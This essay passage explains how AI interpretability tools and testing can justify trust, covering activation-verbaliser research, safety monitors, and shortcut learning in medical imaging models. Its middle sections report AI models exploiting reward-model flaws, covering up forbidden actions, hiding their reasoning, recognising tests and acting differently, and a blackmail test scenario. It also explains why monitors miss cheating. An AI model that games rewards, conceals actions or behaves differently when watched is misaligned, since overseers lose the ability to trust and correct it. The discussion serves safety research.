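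A subtler problem is that the verbaliser began by imitating plausible guesses. Training the two copies from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully.

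Many of the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading were false, and the proportion stayed roughly the same throughout training. General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For example, a description might correctly report a passage about Korean historical records but then name a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby points in a text were also more likely to be true. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but no such check exists for claims about what the model believed, which are the kind people most want to know about.

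Researchers can test some of these claims by changing the model's activations. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations, and applied it to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made the model more likely to obey a request for an odd number instead of giving the even number that would have earned a reward. A random change to the activations had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour was so fragile that the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version.

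The tool has been most valuable for suggesting what to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message gave any obvious reason to. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. As with LIME and the word "Posting", they did not have to trust the explanation, because the data confirmed it.

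In a more demanding trial, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with the tool could identify the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. But when the agents could search the documents used to teach the model about the flaws, searching worked well and the tool added nothing.

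The same paper shows that the tool can miss a model's awareness of being tested, even when the model states it. Models sometimes behave differently if they recognise a test, so the researchers took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcripts where at least one of the tool's descriptions mentioned a test. On ten of 16 sets of tests, the tool found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything. However, in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it. Fifty points are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion did not mention it.

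Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the verbaliser is itself a black box. It might draw conclusions that the original model never drew and describe them as the model's own. It is a very expressive version of what simpler methods call a surrogate, and it explains one opaque network using two more.

### From full understanding to useful monitors

Interpretability teams have changed their aims to match these results. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into readable components. It now concentrates on research that could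 help with safety within about 18 months.

Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that models' written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought less monitorable than those of an earlier model. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining these often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

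Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a significant admission from a group that has done as much as any to develop them, and it seems right given the tools' performance in tests.

None of these methods guarantees how a language model will behave. The closest is the arithmetic in a model such as Steerling-8B, which divides each output exactly among its concepts but covers only the final step. A successful intervention establishes a result only for the inputs researchers tried, but it is good evidence about similar inputs, and better evidence if the same change works on new ones. Hint tests, probes and descriptions in words give weaker evidence because they can be accurate about the cases researchers could check and wrong about the rest.

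The evidence is also better for detecting cheating than for ruling it out. If a monitor reports that a model is cheating, a person can investigate, so the report is useful even if many others are false alarms. It is much harder to interpret the absence of a report. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, and a monitor catches 80% of these cases and never raises a false alarm. When the monitor reports nothing, the chance that the model cheated falls to about 2%. If the monitor catches only 20% of cases, the chance is still about 8%, so the absence of a report is very weak evidence. To tell these monitors apart, developers would have to know how much hidden cheating occurs. They can measure that in models they have deliberately trained to cheat, but not in the models people use. For now, explanations of a language model can give a person a reason to overrule it, but not much reason to rely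 on it.

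## Could testing justify trust without any explanation?

Some philosophers and doctors think the debate between transparent models and post-hoc explanations wrongly assumes that trust requires an explanation. People rely on many things they cannot explain because those things have worked in the past. In their view, a model deserves trust if tests show that it gives the right answers often enough, even if no one knows how.

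### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The usual comparison is with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. The reason to prescribe either drug is that patients get better.

Treatments with plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more cancer and died more often than people who did not take the supplements, and the researchers stopped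 the trial early.

If medical theories are this unreliable, a doctor who chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box may be letting patients die for the sake of an understanding that could be false. Of 10,000 patients with a disease, a model that detects 93% of cases misses 700, which is 200 more than one that detects 95%. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable models against critics who say that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

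Testing an AI model as rigorously as a drug would require more than measuring its accuracy on old hospital records. Drug trials give a treatment to some patients and not to others, then compare their health. The pneumonia model's asthma rule would have passed a test on old records because it correctly predicted who died under existing care. To match a drug trial, researchers would have to let some doctors use the model while others worked without it, then compare what happened to their patients. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, so they would have to approve a model for particular decisions. Even then, a model tested at one hospital may not work as well at another, because X-ray images vary with the machine that took them, while an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere.

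### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this position under the name "computational reliabilism". They argue that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, medical staff could believe a program's chemotherapy doses without knowing how it calculates them. Four kinds of evidence can show that a program is reliable:

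- its outputs match known solutions and experimental data
- its results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- similar systems have a good record in use
- experts in the field endorse it

Durán and Jongsma's theory sets no standard higher than "most of the time", which is low for chemotherapy. They describe COMPAS as "highly accurate", although its predictions were correct for only two-thirds of defendants in Broward County.

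They also hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the warning and want to keep the baby safe. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) similarly argues that trust depends partly on people's goals and how much risk they will accept, so the same evidence can lead them to different decisions.

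Durán and Jongsma's case against transparency is weaker. They use "transparency" to mean a separate algorithm that makes a black box's workings visible, which is a post-hoc explanation. They argue that this algorithm may itself be opaque, so its users need a reason to trust it too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar argument as a paradox. If the explaining model were complete and faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and would not need a separate explanation. An incomplete one would need another model to explain how it relates to the original, and so on forever. But people can stop this regress by testing the explanation, as a developer does by deleting a word that LIME has highlighted. Neither argument applies to the CORELS list, because it has no second model.

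Afroogh and colleagues accept this limit and exclude transparent models from their criticism. They want experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. For groups of AI agents that choose their own tools, they recommend tamper-resistant records of what the agents did and rules that software enforces as they run. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Afroogh's many coauthors, had already warned that explanations could make AI in health care worse. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi's research suggests that people consider explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

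In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that end. The Broward County records support this. Researchers compared predictions with outcomes and found that the three CORELS rules wrongly flag Black defendants far more often than white ones, which reading the rules does not reveal. Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes the example of someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes their neurons firing.

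### What 3,000 successful tests show

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.1\%$$

So the tests show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

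| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 test cases if none fail, and about 4,700 if one does. If experts could check 200 cases a day, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take them 41 years, even if no case failed.

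The tests must also be independent. Ten X-rays of each of 300 patients do not count as 3,000 tests, because a model that is wrong about one image of a patient will probably be wrong about the others.

An excellent overall result can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 1% of patients have an unusual condition, about 30 of the 3,000 tests will involve them. Even if all 30 succeed, the group's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%.

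Above all, the calculation applies only to future cases drawn from the same population, and in the same way, as the test cases. A formal proof, by contrast, covers every case in a stated range, including those nobody has encountered.

### The hospital and the word "portable"

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

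At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. The researchers trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of images from these two places. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use such differences by building training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital.

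| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the networks improved on familiar hospitals and got worse in Indiana.

The original network had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so its combined score came largely from telling the two hospitals apart. Without looking inside the network, testers could have exposed this problem by scoring each hospital separately before anyone tried the network in Indiana.

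Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a clue that is harder to catch. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the images often include the word "PORTABLE". In heatmaps of a network trained on NIH images, this word sometimes counted towards a diagnosis of pneumonia. For one patient, the network counted the suspicious part of the lung as evidence against pneumonia, but the word and the edges of the image still helped raise the predicted risk above that of most patients.

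Doctors everywhere use portable machines for very ill patients, so Zech expects this clue to work at other hospitals. A model that relies on it could pass a test in Indiana and still be of little use, because the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows the patient cannot get out of bed and wants to know what is in the lungs.

Suppose half of all X-rays are portable, and 40% of those show pneumonia, compared with 5% of the rest. A model that detects only the type of machine would have an AUC of 0.75 at every hospital with these rates. Among portable X-rays alone, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. Testing on portable X-rays alone would catch the fault, but testing at more hospitals with the same rates would not. Zech could not fully check the suspicion this way because the NIH data do not record which images are portable.

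### What inspection adds

In this example, looking inside the network gives testers an idea of what to test. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used saliency maps this way on the COVID-19 networks that Oh and Jin discuss. Besides the side markers, the maps highlighted the patients' shoulders, and moving that part of the image shifted the networks' predictions.

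DeGrave and colleagues also found that some misleading clues, such as how patients were positioned, carried over to the new hospitals, so even the networks' reduced scores there may have been too high. They conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explainable AI. Their results support the weaker claim that testers need good ideas about what might mislead a model, which can come from explanations or from medical knowledge. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested whether other types of pneumonia confused its models, using extra test sets that changed which patients counted as positive.

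Knowing the cause of a fault can also help fix it. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes networks that focused on the labels in wrist X-rays. Networks trained with the labels covered paid more attention to the bones. Covering labels would not have solved the problem for Zech and colleagues, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify where it came from.

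### Do human experts meet the same standard?

Defenders of testing also accuse their opponents of a double standard. A radiologist who says "I saw a shadow on the left lung" may have thought of that reason after making the diagnosis. Hospitals accept the answer even though nobody can inspect the radiologist's brain to check it. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that AI must be more transparent than people. They add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they do not fully understand.

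The comparison with doctors is fair within limits, but it supports testing doctors more carefully at least as much as it supports trusting black boxes. Unlike a black-box model, a radiologist can answer a follow-up question, look again, and disregard the fact that an X-ray came from a portable machine if a colleague points it out. People also know roughly which mistakes other people make, but few would have guessed that a network might diagnose pneumonia from the edge of an image. A widely sold model also repeats its mistake in every hospital that buys it, so it can affect far more patients than one doctor's bad habit.

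The double-standard objection also doesn't apply when a transparent model is just as accurate and has no other disadvantage. Hospitals have to accept some opacity in radiologists because nobody can replace a human brain with a readable one, but a court can avoid opacity in a model by choosing the CORELS list over COMPAS.

### Where testing is enough

Testing works best when a model makes the same kind of decision many times, the correct answers soon become known, and conditions stay much the same. Software that reads routine scans can fit this description if doctors confirm the diagnoses by other means. Testing can even support selective trust. Suppose a model correctly reads 98% of sharp images and 58% of blurred ones. If a fifth of images are blurred, its overall accuracy is 90%, but a doctor who knows both figures can accept its answers for sharp images and check the rest. This is possible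 only if the testers thought to measure accuracy separately for the two kinds of image.

Rare disasters are much harder to test for because testing them takes so many cases. Some outcomes also stay hidden. If a court jails a man because a model predicts his re-arrest, nobody will learn whether police would have arrested him again if the court had released him. Even when courts release people, testers must wait about two years to learn whether the prediction was right.

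A new scanner or a new disease can make any model's old test results irrelevant. Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a huge number of successes may not show how they will behave in use. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem when it could prevent them from working in new settings or prevent doctors from making good decisions with them. Continued testing can show that a model has stopped working, but usually only after it has made some mistakes. Someone who knows which features the model relies on may be able to predict that a new scanner will cause errors.

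Testing also does little for a person who wants to contest a decision. Binns (2017) argues that those who use automated systems owe the people affected a justification. A failure rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 wrong decisions in a million, and the people who received them cannot use that rate to show that their decisions were wrong. Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications suggests a partial answer, since a person could review the case afresh without explaining the model. This can work for a diagnosis, because another doctor can examine the patient. It works less well for a prediction of re-arrest, because the event has not happened and the reviewer has nothing to examine. A defendant such as Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, needs the formula to show that the mistake changed his score.
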